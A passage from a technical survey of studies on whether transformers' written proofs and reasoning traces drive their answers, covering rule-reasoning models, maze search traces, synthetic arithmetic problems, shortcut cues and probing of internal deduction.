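The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Clark and colleagues first trained RuleTaker on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams, and Saha and colleagues skipped that step for PRover. If the extra training had any effect, it should have helped RuleTaker, so it probably doesn't explain PRover's lead. A better control would be PRover itself, trained on the same shallow questions with its proof components switched off.

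### How proofs can help without the model using them

Saha and colleagues attribute PRover's lead to the extra training signal from the proofs and to "an inductive bias for making proof-based predictions". The inductive bias can't be literally true of the answers, because PRover doesn't base them on its proofs. The extra training signal is a plausible explanation, and the training procedure shows how it could work.

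If φ stands for the parameters of the encoder that PRover's three classifiers share, each training step adjusts them according to

∇φ L = ∇φ L(answer) + ∇φ L(node) + ∇φ L(edge),

where each term is the direction in which changing φ would affect one classifier's error. When PRover leaves a necessary rule out of a proof, the node term pushes the encoder towards representing that rule as relevant. The same layers produce the summary embedding that the answer classifier uses, so the summary may improve too. For negation the link is more direct, because PRover computes the negation-as-failure node from the summary itself.

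Any benefit from the proofs is in the encoder by the end of training, and it may be modest. Saha and colleagues repeated the test in which Clark and colleagues deleted a theory's sentences one at a time. For 78.1% of questions, PRover's answer changed whenever the deleted sentence was one that every proof needs, and stayed the same otherwise. The figure for RuleTaker was 74.5%. *Reasoning in Transformers* found shortcuts in a model trained on whole proofs, so training on proofs does not reliably prevent them.

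### Mazes with the wrong search

Researchers can train one model on correct proofs and another on corrupted ones to test whether a proof's content matters when the model writes it *before* the answer. The closest controlled experiments use mazes and arithmetic instead of rule reasoning, and their intermediate steps are traces, not proofs.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers from scratch to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. The models have the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, though a smaller vocabulary reduces this to about 380 million. Before the path, each model writes a trace of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest value of

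f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The trace has a "create" line for each cell that A\* adds to the list and a "close" line for each cell it finishes with. A program can replay these lines and find the first illegal one, such as a line that enters a wall or closes a cell that was never on the list.

Valmeekam and colleagues then made a *swapped* dataset by shuffling the traces among the mazes. Each maze keeps its correct path but comes with the search of some unrelated maze. They used 500,000 training mazes, either without loops or with randomly placed walls, and tested on 1,000 mazes of each kind. The table gives the percentage of correct paths, and in the last column the percentage of those that came with a valid trace when the model had trained on correct traces:

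| Training mazes | Test mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | Same kind | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 97.7 |
| Loop-free | Long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 92.0 |
| Loop-free | Caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | – |
| Random walls | Same kind | – | 56.2 | 89.1 | 81.1 |
| Random walls | Loop-free | – | 40.8 | 45.8 | 89.0 |
| Random walls | Caves | – | 62.1 | 95.4 | 85.2 |

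The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they matched or beat the models trained on correct traces on nearly every test. The loop-free swapped model also did far better than a model trained to write only paths. In a second pair of models, trained on random walls from a different starting point, the one trained on swapped traces again did better, scoring 86.8% against 64.9% for the one trained on correct traces.

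Training these models on traces can greatly improve their answers even when the traces have nothing to do with the question. It is less clear why this helps. A long trace gives a transformer more computation before it outputs a path, whatever the trace contains. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that a trace works like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, and that it need not make sense to people.

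The swapped model's path can't follow from the search it has written, because that search is for another maze. The model trained on correct traces may still use its own search, since it is a different network and may have learned to produce paths differently. But the model trained on correct loop-free traces doesn't always copy its path from the trace. In 8.2% of its responses across all the test sets, the trace broke no rule of A\* but led to a different path from the one the model gave.

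Invalid traces with correct paths are weaker evidence, because a single bad line makes a whole trace invalid. In a separate experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens and tested on longer ones. Among correct paths, the share with a valid trace fell from 87.9% within the trained range to 51.8% at 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. A trace of that length has about 850 lines, so if errors were independent, 51.8% validity would mean about one bad line in 1,300. Many of the invalid traces may have been nearly perfect searches that still led to the correct path.

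### When swapped traces stop helping

Another experiment complicates the claim that content doesn't matter. Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set of 50,000 mazes. Accuracy fell at first, then rose again as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. The reason may be that when half the traces are swapped, the model can't predict whether the next trace will be about the maze it was given.

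They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on ordinary text, on loop-free mazes:

| Test mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Caves | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
| Random walls | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 |

Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, which seems generous. Models fine-tuned on swapped traces do worse than those fine-tuned on correct traces on all four kinds of maze, and worse than those fine-tuned without traces on three. They beat the original model, but so do models fine-tuned on paths alone. Correct traces help a lot on mazes with long corridors. Irrelevant traces may therefore help only networks that are trained from scratch and can't learn the task from paths alone.

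### Rewarding only the answer

Developers of recent reasoning models often train them further with *outcome-based reinforcement learning*. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and training makes the attempts with correct answers more likely. The reward ignores the trace. Valmeekam and colleagues applied a common method of this kind, GRPO, to their models, using 10,000 new mazes. The table covers test mazes of the same kind as in training:

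| Training traces | Correct paths before | Correct paths after | Valid traces before | Valid traces after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, correct | 79.9 | 89.6 | 97 | 98 |
| Loop-free, swapped | 83.3 | 99.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walls, correct | 56.2 | 89.1 | 81 | 43 |
| Random walls, swapped | 89.1 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 |

The "valid" columns again cover only correct paths. Multiplying the two percentages in the third row shows that the share of mazes with both a correct path and a valid trace fell from 45.6% to 38.7%, while the share with a correct path and an *invalid* trace rose from 10.6% to 50.4%. So the whole net gain in accuracy came from correct paths with invalid traces. The main new error was closing a cell that wasn't on the list. Across all the test sets, it rose from 18% to 40% of first errors and error-free responses combined.

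On loop-free mazes, though, the traces stayed almost entirely valid. Rewarding only the answer can therefore preserve the traces' validity or destroy it. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that this kind of training guarantees nothing about the trace, and argue that people should not read traces as showing how a model reaches its answers.

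Training that rewards only the final answer can also produce valid traces where none existed before. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified one-layer transformer and a task that resembles a chain of rules. The input lists the links of two separate chains in any order and names a starting point, and the model must name the end of that chain. The reward is 1 for the right end and 0 for the wrong one. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can always answer in a single step, however long the chains. A model that writes intermediate points can succeed, either by following the chain directly to its end or by moving back and forth along it until it reaches the end. Both methods earn nearly full reward, but training leads the model to use the direct one.

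The proof requires that enough training examples start near the end of a chain for the model to sometimes succeed early on. As such examples become rarer, training on long chains becomes infeasible. The theorem also concerns a task that *requires* written steps, whereas Qwen3-8B solved nearly all the loop-free mazes without any.

The evidence from larger models is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) describes using GRPO on a language model with very little prior training on traces. The researchers sorted the traces behind 601 wrong answers into six types of error and found that early errors typically carried through to the end. This suggests that later steps build on earlier ones, but the sample contains only wrong answers, so it leaves out any trace in which the model recovered from a mistake.

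### Word problems with checkable steps

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, ran similar experiments on iGSM, a synthetic set of arithmetic word problems. In one of their examples, each manatee has 18 ilea, each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a marsh has. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, so the trace runs:

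```
ilea per manatee    = 18
manatees per marsh  = 3 + 18  = 21
glands per manatee  = 21
organs per manatee  = 21 + 18 = 16
organs per marsh    = 21 * 16 = 14
```

The problem also mentions walruses, which the trace should leave out. This task is much closer to rule reasoning than maze search is, because each line uses earlier results and the text contains distractors. A program checks that each line uses the right quantities, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the last line answers the question.

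The models have 124 million parameters and the design of GPT-2, an early language model. They trained from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and took tests with up to 23. This is how the *clean* model, which saw only valid traces, did on 4,096 problems of each length:

| Operations | Right answers | Invalid traces among right answers | Invalid traces overall | Right answers among invalid traces |
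|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 41 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 7.5 | 19.8 | 32 |
| 21 | 77.8 | 12.5 | 29.1 | 33 |
| 22 | 67.8 | 21.4 | 43.3 | 34 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 31.6 | 57.6 | 32 |

Puduppully and colleagues emphasise the third column. Even with perfect training data, a correct answer is less likely to come with a valid trace as problems get longer. At 23 operations, almost a third of correct answers come with an invalid trace.

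The last two columns, calculated from their counts, suggest that the answers still depend on the traces. Invalid traces become far more common, but the chance of a right answer after one stays at about a third. (The 41% at 15 operations rests on only 49 traces.) A third is more than the roughly 15% a model would score here by always answering 0, since any product with a zero in it is zero. But it is far below the rate for PRover, which was right at least 98% of the time when its depth-5 proof was wrong.

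Many of the right answers after an invalid trace also have an innocent explanation. At 23 operations there are 750 of them. In 366 cases the trace fails a check on its form, usually because a line doesn't parse. In the other 384 the trace looks fine and the arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't fit the problem. The reasons for the right answer in those cases are:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
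| The wrong quantity or result had the right value | 234 |
| A later step multiplied the wrong value by zero | 119 |
| The wrong value reached the final calculation but made no difference | 20 |
| The model never used the wrong value | 4 |
| Other | 7 |

In one trace, for example, the model should have added 7 to the number of organs an owl has, but it added 7 to the number of cells. Both numbers were 0, so the sum was the same. In at least 377 of the 384 cases, copying the last line of the trace would give the right answer. These traces are invalid as derivations, but they are not evidence that the model got its answer from anywhere other than the trace.

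### Swapping and shuffling the steps

Puduppully and colleagues then trained models on corrupted traces. As with the mazes, the *swapped* model trained on traces from other problems. For the *shuffled* models, they took the first 10%, 30% or more of the sentences in each trace and scrambled all their tokens into a single block, leaving the remaining sentences alone. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

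| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| 100% shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

None of the swapped or shuffled models ever wrote a valid trace.

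A model that wrote no trace (the row above) did better than the swapped model's 81.7%, so that score shouldn't be interpreted in the same way as the similar maze result. The swapped traces contributed nothing measurable, and the model solved these problems in spite of them because most of the problems are short. Nearly half need four operations or fewer, and the swapped model got almost all of those right. Its accuracy fell to 66% at eight operations, 37% at ten and 20% at fifteen. Beyond the trained range, it was barely above the 15% that comes from always answering 0. Giving each problem a swapped trace with the right number of operations made no real difference, so trace length wasn't the obstacle.

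On long problems, then, the content of the training traces matters a great deal. At 15 operations, clean traces add 74 points over no trace, while swapped traces add nothing. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that this differs from the maze results because unfamiliar mazes change the layout within a grid of fixed size, whereas longer word problems need more steps that depend on one another. A transformer can do only a limited number of these steps before it has to write out intermediate results. This explanation is reasonable but untested, because the maze experiment with longer traces covered only the model trained on correct traces.

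The 10% shuffled model answers as well as the clean one without ever writing a valid trace, but this result also needs careful interpretation. The checker rejects any trace that contains a scrambled block, so validity was bound to be zero even though most of the information is still there. Scrambling always runs to the end of a sentence, so the "10%" setting scrambles about 21% of the tokens on average and leaves the rest readable. The scrambled tokens still include the names and values of the quantities. They are also in the first sentences, which often just repeat numbers given in the problem, so the model can look those up again and carry on from there.

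At the 30% setting, where the scrambled block holds about 29% of the tokens, accuracy at 20 operations drops from 83.3% to 43.5%. That is still well above the 18% of the model without traces, so the readable part of the trace remains useful. At 75% and above, the models often failed to finish their output on long problems, so those scores are hard to interpret. The shuffled models show that a trace can fail a strict test of validity and still contain most of what the model needs. They are poor evidence that meaning is irrelevant, because accuracy falls as more of the meaning is lost.

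A similar caution applies to traces that end in a wrong answer. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that a weaker model could learn more from such traces written by a stronger model than from traces written by people. The researchers attribute this to the difference in style between the two. A trace with a wrong final answer can also consist mostly of correct steps.

Neither the maze study nor the word-problem study edits a trained model's trace to see whether its answer changes. Puduppully and colleagues say they do not measure whether a trace is a faithful record. The two studies share two authors, Palod and Kambhampati, so their agreement on the general message is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

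### Learned reasoning on the same problems

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), who created iGSM, drew a much more favourable conclusion from it. In *Physics of Language Models*, they trained the same kind of model on the same kind of problem, and they give three main arguments that it learns to reason.

Ye and colleagues' model solves problems longer than any it was trained on. They calculate that problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion solution patterns, far too many for a small network to memorise. They report 76.8% accuracy at 23 operations, counting an answer only if the whole trace is valid. By the same standard, the clean model of Puduppully and colleagues scores 39.7%, and doubling its training raises this only to 41.3%. Nobody has explained the difference. Some of the mismatch between answers and traces in the later study may therefore come from its weaker model.

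The second argument is that the model almost never calculates a quantity it doesn't need, which suggests that it plans before it writes. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by training a model on traces that calculate every quantity in the problem. At 15 operations, only 40% of its traces were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the clean model. They also changed which quantity the problems asked for. The clean model then sometimes calculated quantities needed only for the original question, and these made up 89% to 97% of its unnecessary quantities. Its short traces are therefore partly a result of the training data. But most of its traces for the new questions had no unnecessary steps, and at 20 operations only 3.7% of the correct ones had any, so the model does take the question into account.

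The third argument comes from the network's internal activations. Ye and colleagues froze the trained model and fitted a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from its activations whether a given quantity is necessary for the answer. At the end of the problem statement, before the model had written any steps, the probe was right 99.8% of the time on problems with 15 operations and 94.7% on problems with 23. The same method did much worse on an untrained network. The probe also helps to explain the model's mistakes, because when the model wrote an unnecessary step, the probe had usually classified the quantity in that step as necessary beforehand.

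This is good evidence that the model works out *which* steps to write before it writes them, but it doesn't show that the model has also calculated the values by then. The probe for a quantity's value treats the value as unknown until the trace has calculated it, so it wasn't designed to detect earlier calculation. A model could plan the whole trace internally and still need the written steps to get the answer, which would fit the poor scores of the model trained without traces.

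The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ye and colleagues show that the network represents the structure of the problem, and Puduppully and colleagues show that the text it writes can depart from that structure even when its answer is correct.

### No comparable test on rule reasoning

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a model on corrupted proofs for RuleTaker or ProofWriter questions. The closest experiments leave proofs out or change their format. For example, Gontier and colleagues trained a model on kinship puzzles without proofs.

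Rule reasoning resembles the word problems more than the mazes, since each step of a deep proof needs the conclusion of an earlier one. Training on swapped proofs would therefore probably hurt accuracy on deep questions, but the existing datasets may be too easy to show it. RuleTaker, which is trained without proofs, answers 97.6% of depth-5 questions correctly after training on questions up to depth 3. A model trained on swapped proofs might do about as well, which would only confirm that these questions don't require a written proof.

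A more informative experiment would use theories deep enough that a model trained only on answers would fail. It would compare training on correct proofs, swapped proofs and no proofs, with the proof always before the answer. The experimenter would have to swap proofs without regard to the labels. If questions exchanged proofs only with others that had the same label, every "unknown" question would still come with "None", and the proof would reveal the answer. The experimenter would then have to edit the proofs written by the model trained on correct ones, because comparing the three models' scores would show only what each had gained from its training.

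## How a model can answer correctly without the written proof

If a model gives a right answer with a wrong proof and did not take the answer from the proof, the answer has two likely sources. One is a statistical shortcut, such as relying on the number of rules. The other is *implicit deduction*, in which the model may get from "Charlie is blue" to "Charlie is quiet" in its internal activations, then make a mistake when it writes the steps down.

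On questions like those in its training data, a model can give nearly perfect answers either by correct deduction or by a shortcut such as counting rules, so accuracy there can't show which it uses. A model that counts rules will do badly when true statements no longer tend to appear with long theories, while correct deduction works equally well on any mix of questions. Researchers therefore train a model on one mix and test it on another, keeping the vocabulary and the logic the same.

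### SimpleLogic

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) designed SimpleLogic, a stripped-down form of rule reasoning, for this test. Every theory is about one person, Alice, and each question is whether she has a given property. A theory uses 5 to 30 properties from a list of 150 adjectives. It has at most four times as many rules as properties, and each rule has one to three conditions. There is no negation, statements without a proof count as false, and proof depth runs from 0 to 6.

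Zhang and colleagues generate questions in two ways. Their *Rule-Priority* method picks facts and rules at random, then works out what follows. If it picks "Alice is kind", "kind people are young" and "young and rich people are quiet", then "Alice is young" is true and "Alice is quiet" is false. The *Label-Priority* method first chooses at random which properties Alice has, then adds only rules that fit. If she is young but not quiet, it can't add a rule that all young people are quiet. Each method can produce any SimpleLogic question, but some kinds of theory are more common under one method than the other.

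Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer closely related to RoBERTa, to output only true or false. The table shows its answer accuracy at each depth:

| Training data | Test data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
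| Labels first | Labels first | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |

BERT is almost perfect on the kind of data it trained on and much worse on the other kind. Training on both kinds fixed this, but accuracy at depth 6 still fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues adjusted the labels-first method to create more alternative proofs.

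Zhang and colleagues set BERT's parameters by hand so that each layer after the first carries out one round of deduction, adding the conclusion of every rule whose conditions hold. A BERT with *n* layers can handle proofs of up to *n* − 2 steps this way, and their 12-layer version answered every question up to depth 10 correctly. A transformer can therefore do this deduction without writing out the steps, but ordinary training did not produce such parameters.

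Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT has not learned to reason, and it clearly hasn't learned a procedure that works across the whole range of problems. But the model trained on rules-first data gets 99.3% of labels-first questions right at depth 2 and 96.0% at depth 3, which would be surprising if it used only cues that differ between the two datasets. It may do something close to deduction on short chains and rely on cues for long ones.

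### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

In SimpleLogic, adding a rule can create a new proof but can never break an existing one. The more rules a theory has, the more likely it is that a given statement follows from it. In the rules-first data, 49.9% of questions with 38 rules are true, compared with 92.7% of those with 80. The same tendency will appear in almost any dataset unless someone deliberately removes it. (The argument doesn't carry over to negation as failure, where a new rule that makes Erin kind would break every proof that relies on "Erin is not kind".)

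The number of facts and the length of the rules are similar cues. More facts make a statement easier to prove, and longer rules make it harder because more conditions have to hold. Cues predict the answer much better in combination. Among rules-first questions with exactly 15 facts, the answer is true for 90.8%. The figure rises to 97.5% when the average rule length also falls within a narrow range, and to 99.1% when there are also exactly 58 rules.

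Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERT was using the number of rules by making a balanced version of the rules-first data, in which about half the questions are true at every rule count up to 80. The model trained on the original data scored 95.5% at depth 6 on the original test questions but 88.3% on the balanced ones, so it was using the number of rules. On labels-first questions at depth 6, a model trained on the balanced data scored 68.1%, up from 57.3% with the original data. That is still far below the 99.0% of a model trained on labels-first data, so the number of rules accounts for only part of the failure.

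Removing every cue isn't practical. If the answer is "true" for a share *p* of some group of questions, balancing that group means throwing away most of the true ones, so the researchers have to generate at least 0.5/(1 − *p*) times as much data. For the three groups above, that is about 5.5, 20 and 56 times as much. There are probably also cues that nobody has thought of.

The same doubt applies to RuleTaker, which answers deep questions well without writing a proof. A test by Clark and colleagues eases this doubt somewhat. They deleted one sentence at a time, which barely changes the number of rules or facts, and RuleTaker's answer correctly flipped 81% of the time when the sentence was essential. A model that only counted sentences wouldn't do that, although RuleTaker might still be using a subtler cue.

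### What training on proofs changes

*Reasoning in Transformers* describes a repeat of this experiment with two models that also learn from proofs. Both are based on BART, a transformer about the size of BERT that can write text. WP-BART writes a whole proof followed by "TRUE" or "FALSE". SIP-BART picks one rule at a time, and an ordinary program applies the rule and updates the list of known facts. These are the shares of right answers across all depths:

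| Training data | Test data | BERT (answer only) | WP-BART | SIP-BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels first | Labels first | 98.6 | 93.9 | 99.98 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 75.0 | 80.6 | 99.87 |
| Rules first | Rules first | 98.5 | 84.5 | 99.99 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 84.7 | 75.2 | 99.99 |
| Balanced | Balanced | 97.9 | 89.9 | 99.99 |
| Balanced | Labels first | 87.5 | 83.2 | 99.99 |

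BERT again does well only on familiar data. Writing a whole proof doesn't solve the problem, and WP-BART scores below BERT in seven of the nine combinations of training and test data.

The researchers conclude that WP-BART still learns shortcuts, including the number of rules, but the evidence for that one is weak. When the test questions change from rules-first to balanced, BERT's accuracy drops from 98.5% to 96.4%, as would be expected if it relies on the number of rules. WP-BART's accuracy rises slightly, from 84.5% to 85.5%.

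There is better evidence for a shortcut based on depth. In the rules-first data, deeper questions are more often false. Here is how WP-BART does on them after training on labels-first data:

| Depth | Questions that are true | True questions it gets right | All questions it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 65% | 74% | 83.3% |
| 3 | 54% | 35% | 65.5% |
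| 4 | 40% | 18% | 67.3% |
| 5 | 30% | 7% | 72.0% |
| 6 | 24% | 3% | 76.5% |

At the greatest depths, the model answers "false" nearly every time, which makes its accuracy seem to recover. Always answering "false" would score about 76% at depth 6. BERT's rise from 53.0% to 69.2% in the last row of Zhang and colleagues' results may have the same cause.

### Did WP-BART's proofs mislead it?

WP-BART's poor scores could be a sign that its answers depend on its proofs, so that bad proofs lead to bad answers. BERT gets 98.5% of rules-first questions right using a learned mixture of deduction and cues, and a BART model of similar size should be able to learn the same mixture. If WP-BART answered that way and ignored its own proof, it should score about as well, but it scores 84.5%.

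The table above fits this idea too. After training on labels-first data, nearly all of WP-BART's mistakes are true statements that it calls false. A model that takes its answer from its proof would make this kind of mistake whenever it failed to find a proof that exists, because a failed search is supposed to end in "FALSE". But a model that ignored its proof and answered "false" to any question that looked deep would make the same mistakes.

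After training on rules-first data, WP-BART errs in the other direction. On questions of the same kind, it labels false statements true in 11.7% of all cases and true statements false in 3.8%. It answers only 84.3% of depth-0 questions correctly, compared with 99.8% for BERT. Long, error-prone proofs can't explain the errors at depth 0, but the model might be generating spurious proofs for statements that have none.

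The models' training is another possible explanation. BERT trained only on the answer, whereas WP-BART trained mostly on the words of the proof. The researchers also suspect that WP-BART had trouble learning to write failed searches. They scored only its answers, so nobody knows how often its wrong answers follow wrong proofs. The drop in accuracy is a reason to suspect that its answers depend on its proofs, but showing this would require replacing WP-BART's proof with a correct one just before it writes the last word.

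### Picking one rule at a time

SIP-BART gets at least 99.8% of answers right on every combination of training and test data. At each step, the network receives the question, the rules and the facts known so far, and outputs either a rule to apply or a final "True" or "False". If the rule is usable, a program adds the rule's conclusion to the facts. Otherwise, it records the mistake and queries the network again.

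This makes the usual cues much less useful. The number of rules can help predict whether a statement is true, but not which rule applies next. SIP-BART also had more training data, because splitting the proofs into steps turned 840,000 problems into nearly 4 million examples. The researchers accept that this may explain part of its advantage.

Unlike iterative ProofWriter, SIP-BART leaves the final verdict to the network, so a shortcut could still make it stop early. It rarely does. The researchers found four kinds of inconsistency in its proofs:

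| Mistake | Highest rate in any test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a rule that isn't in the theory | 0.87% | Writes "courageous" where the rule has "fearless", or leaves out the condition "charming" |
| Uses a rule whose conditions don't hold | 0.02% | Takes the conclusion of the last rule for a fact, because the facts come right after it |
| Answers "True" too early | 0.007% | Derives "adorable" when the question asks about "cute" |
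| Answers "False" too early | 0.02% | Stops with one usable rule left |

The synonym mistakes come from BART's earlier training on ordinary text, where "cute" and "adorable" are nearly interchangeable. Most of these mistakes don't affect the answer, because the program discards invented rules, and stopping one rule early usually doesn't change the answer when the statement is false. So SIP-BART also has slightly more right answers than consistent proofs, even though it reaches its answers through the derivation.

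### Getting the network to deduce without writing

BERT tended to learn shortcuts from true-or-false labels, but better training can produce something much closer to implicit deduction. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on rules-first questions with up to 30 properties and a depth of up to 6. They measured the depth of an unprovable question as the number of rounds of deduction before nothing new follows. They also balanced true and false questions at every depth, so that depth would not predict the answer.

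They also paired most questions with a near-copy that has the opposite answer. To make a provable statement unprovable, for example, a program might remove a rule that the proof needs and add one with the same conclusion but conditions that don't hold. A model that only counts things would then find almost no difference between the two theories. Across the combined data, the correlation between the number of rules and the answer fell from 0.28 to 0.02. Vompa and Tammet point out that a transformer might still learn to recognise the altered copies and treat them differently.

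The most important change was to train the model on two kinds of answer together. Each training example contains the problem, a *direct* answer, and a written derivation that ends in its own answer. A mask lets the direct answer and the derivation attend to the problem but not to each other, so changing the derivation can't change the direct answer, either during training or afterwards.

The table gives accuracy on labels-first questions, which none of these models trained on:

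| Layers | Direct, depth 0–6 | Written out, depth 0–6 | Direct, depth 7–12 | Written out, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 24 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 70.0 | 91.0 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 48 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 76.2 | 93.9 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 96 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 77.8 | 96.0 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

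Up to depth 6, direct answers become nearly as accurate as written-out ones as the network gets more layers. With 48 layers or more, the difference is within one percentage point at each of these depths. Zhang and colleagues' BERT, which also trained on rules-first data, fell to 57.3% on labels-first questions at depth 6, so what these networks learned transfers much better to a change of data. Beyond depth 6, writing out the derivation still improves accuracy, even with 128 layers.

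The extra layers help only if the network is also trained to write derivations. Without that training, direct accuracy up to depth 6 was 65.6% with 8 layers, 53.9% with 16 and 61.6% with 32. In PRover, training on proofs also improved answers that could not depend on the proof, though the effect was weaker.

Direct answers can be more accurate than written-out ones when theories are larger. On theories with up to 60 properties, twice the maximum in training, a 128-layer network correctly answered 98.9% of labels-first questions up to depth 6 when it answered directly and 97.0% when it wrote out a derivation. It therefore answered at least 1.9% of these questions correctly without a written derivation but wrongly when it wrote one out.

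These networks are tiny, and their input is tagged symbols rather than English. Each tag marks a symbol as a fact, a condition or a conclusion, so the networks don't have to parse sentences. Still, they show that a model can reach the right answer without a shortcut even when its written proof is wrong.

### A valid proof of steps the network did not take

Vompa and Tammet also studied how the networks reach their direct answers, using a probe to check, layer by layer, which statements each network represents as provable. The probe identified provable intermediate facts increasingly well in networks with more layers, as one would expect if the network derives them one after another.

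The timing suggests the network also uses another method. When every rule had three conditions, the answer to a question of depth *d* became readable after about *d* layers, which fits one round of deduction per layer. When every rule had a single condition, it became readable after about log₂ *d* layers, sooner than one round per layer would allow. The network may instead be merging rules. From "blue people are kind" and "kind people are young", it can form "blue people are young", and each further layer can double the length of the chain a merged rule covers.

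A network that merges rules never has to work out that Charlie is kind. If it then writes a proof that includes "Charlie is kind", the proof can be valid without describing how the network got its answer. Vompa and Tammet think the real method may lie somewhere between merging rules and deriving facts one round at a time. Neither fully explains their results, since deriving facts one round at a time should take only about six layers at depth 6, while direct answers to labels-first questions needed 48 layers to catch up.

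### Reading a proof from the network

In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the whole proof from inside LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on ProofWriter questions of depth 0 and 1. They used the model's *attention*, the weights that control how much it draws on each part of the text. From the attention between the question and each sentence of the theory, they used a simple classifier to predict which sentences the proof needs and where each belongs in it. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0 is no better than with an untrained network and 100 is perfect.

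After further training on the task, LLaMA answered all the depth-1 questions correctly. With four sentences in the theory, the classifier scored 48 at finding the sentences needed for the proof and 96 at placing them in the proof. With 24 sentences, it scored 17 and 94. The high placement scores may reflect little more than an ability to tell the rule from the facts, since each proof applies only one rule.

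The low scores for finding the needed sentences may mean that LLaMA's attention doesn't concentrate on them when there are many others. But Hou and colleagues averaged the attention over all of the model's *attention heads*, the separate units that compute it, which could easily hide a few heads that do pick out the right sentences.

Hou and colleagues found that LLaMA, without further training, was more accurate on groups of questions where the classifier placed the sentences better, with a correlation of 0.71. This could mean that LLaMA uses the proof it represents, or only that some questions are easier both to answer and to decode. They note that a network can contain information it never uses. To find out whether LLaMA uses this information, someone has to change it and see what happens to the answer.

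They removed attention heads only for a different model and task, in which GPT-2 had to find a number by rank, such as the third-smallest in a list. Removing the 10% of heads most sensitive to the size of the numbers lowered accuracy sharply, whereas removing 40% of the heads most sensitive to position made little difference. For ProofWriter, their results show that part of the proof can be read from LLaMA's attention, but not that the model's answers depend on it.

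### Changing the deduction inside the network

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, went further with a much simpler problem. Their network receives the links of a tree in scrambled order, along with the root and a goal at the end of one branch, and has to write the path from the root to the goal. This is like a chain of rules with one condition each, except that several rules may apply at each point and only one leads to the goal. The network therefore has to look ahead to write even the first step correctly. It has six layers and 1.2 million parameters, and it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

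Brinkmann and colleagues found that the network works backwards from the goal. The first layer joins each point to the one above it, and each later layer moves one level up, so six layers can cover five links. The written path runs from the root down, the reverse of the order in which the network finds the steps.

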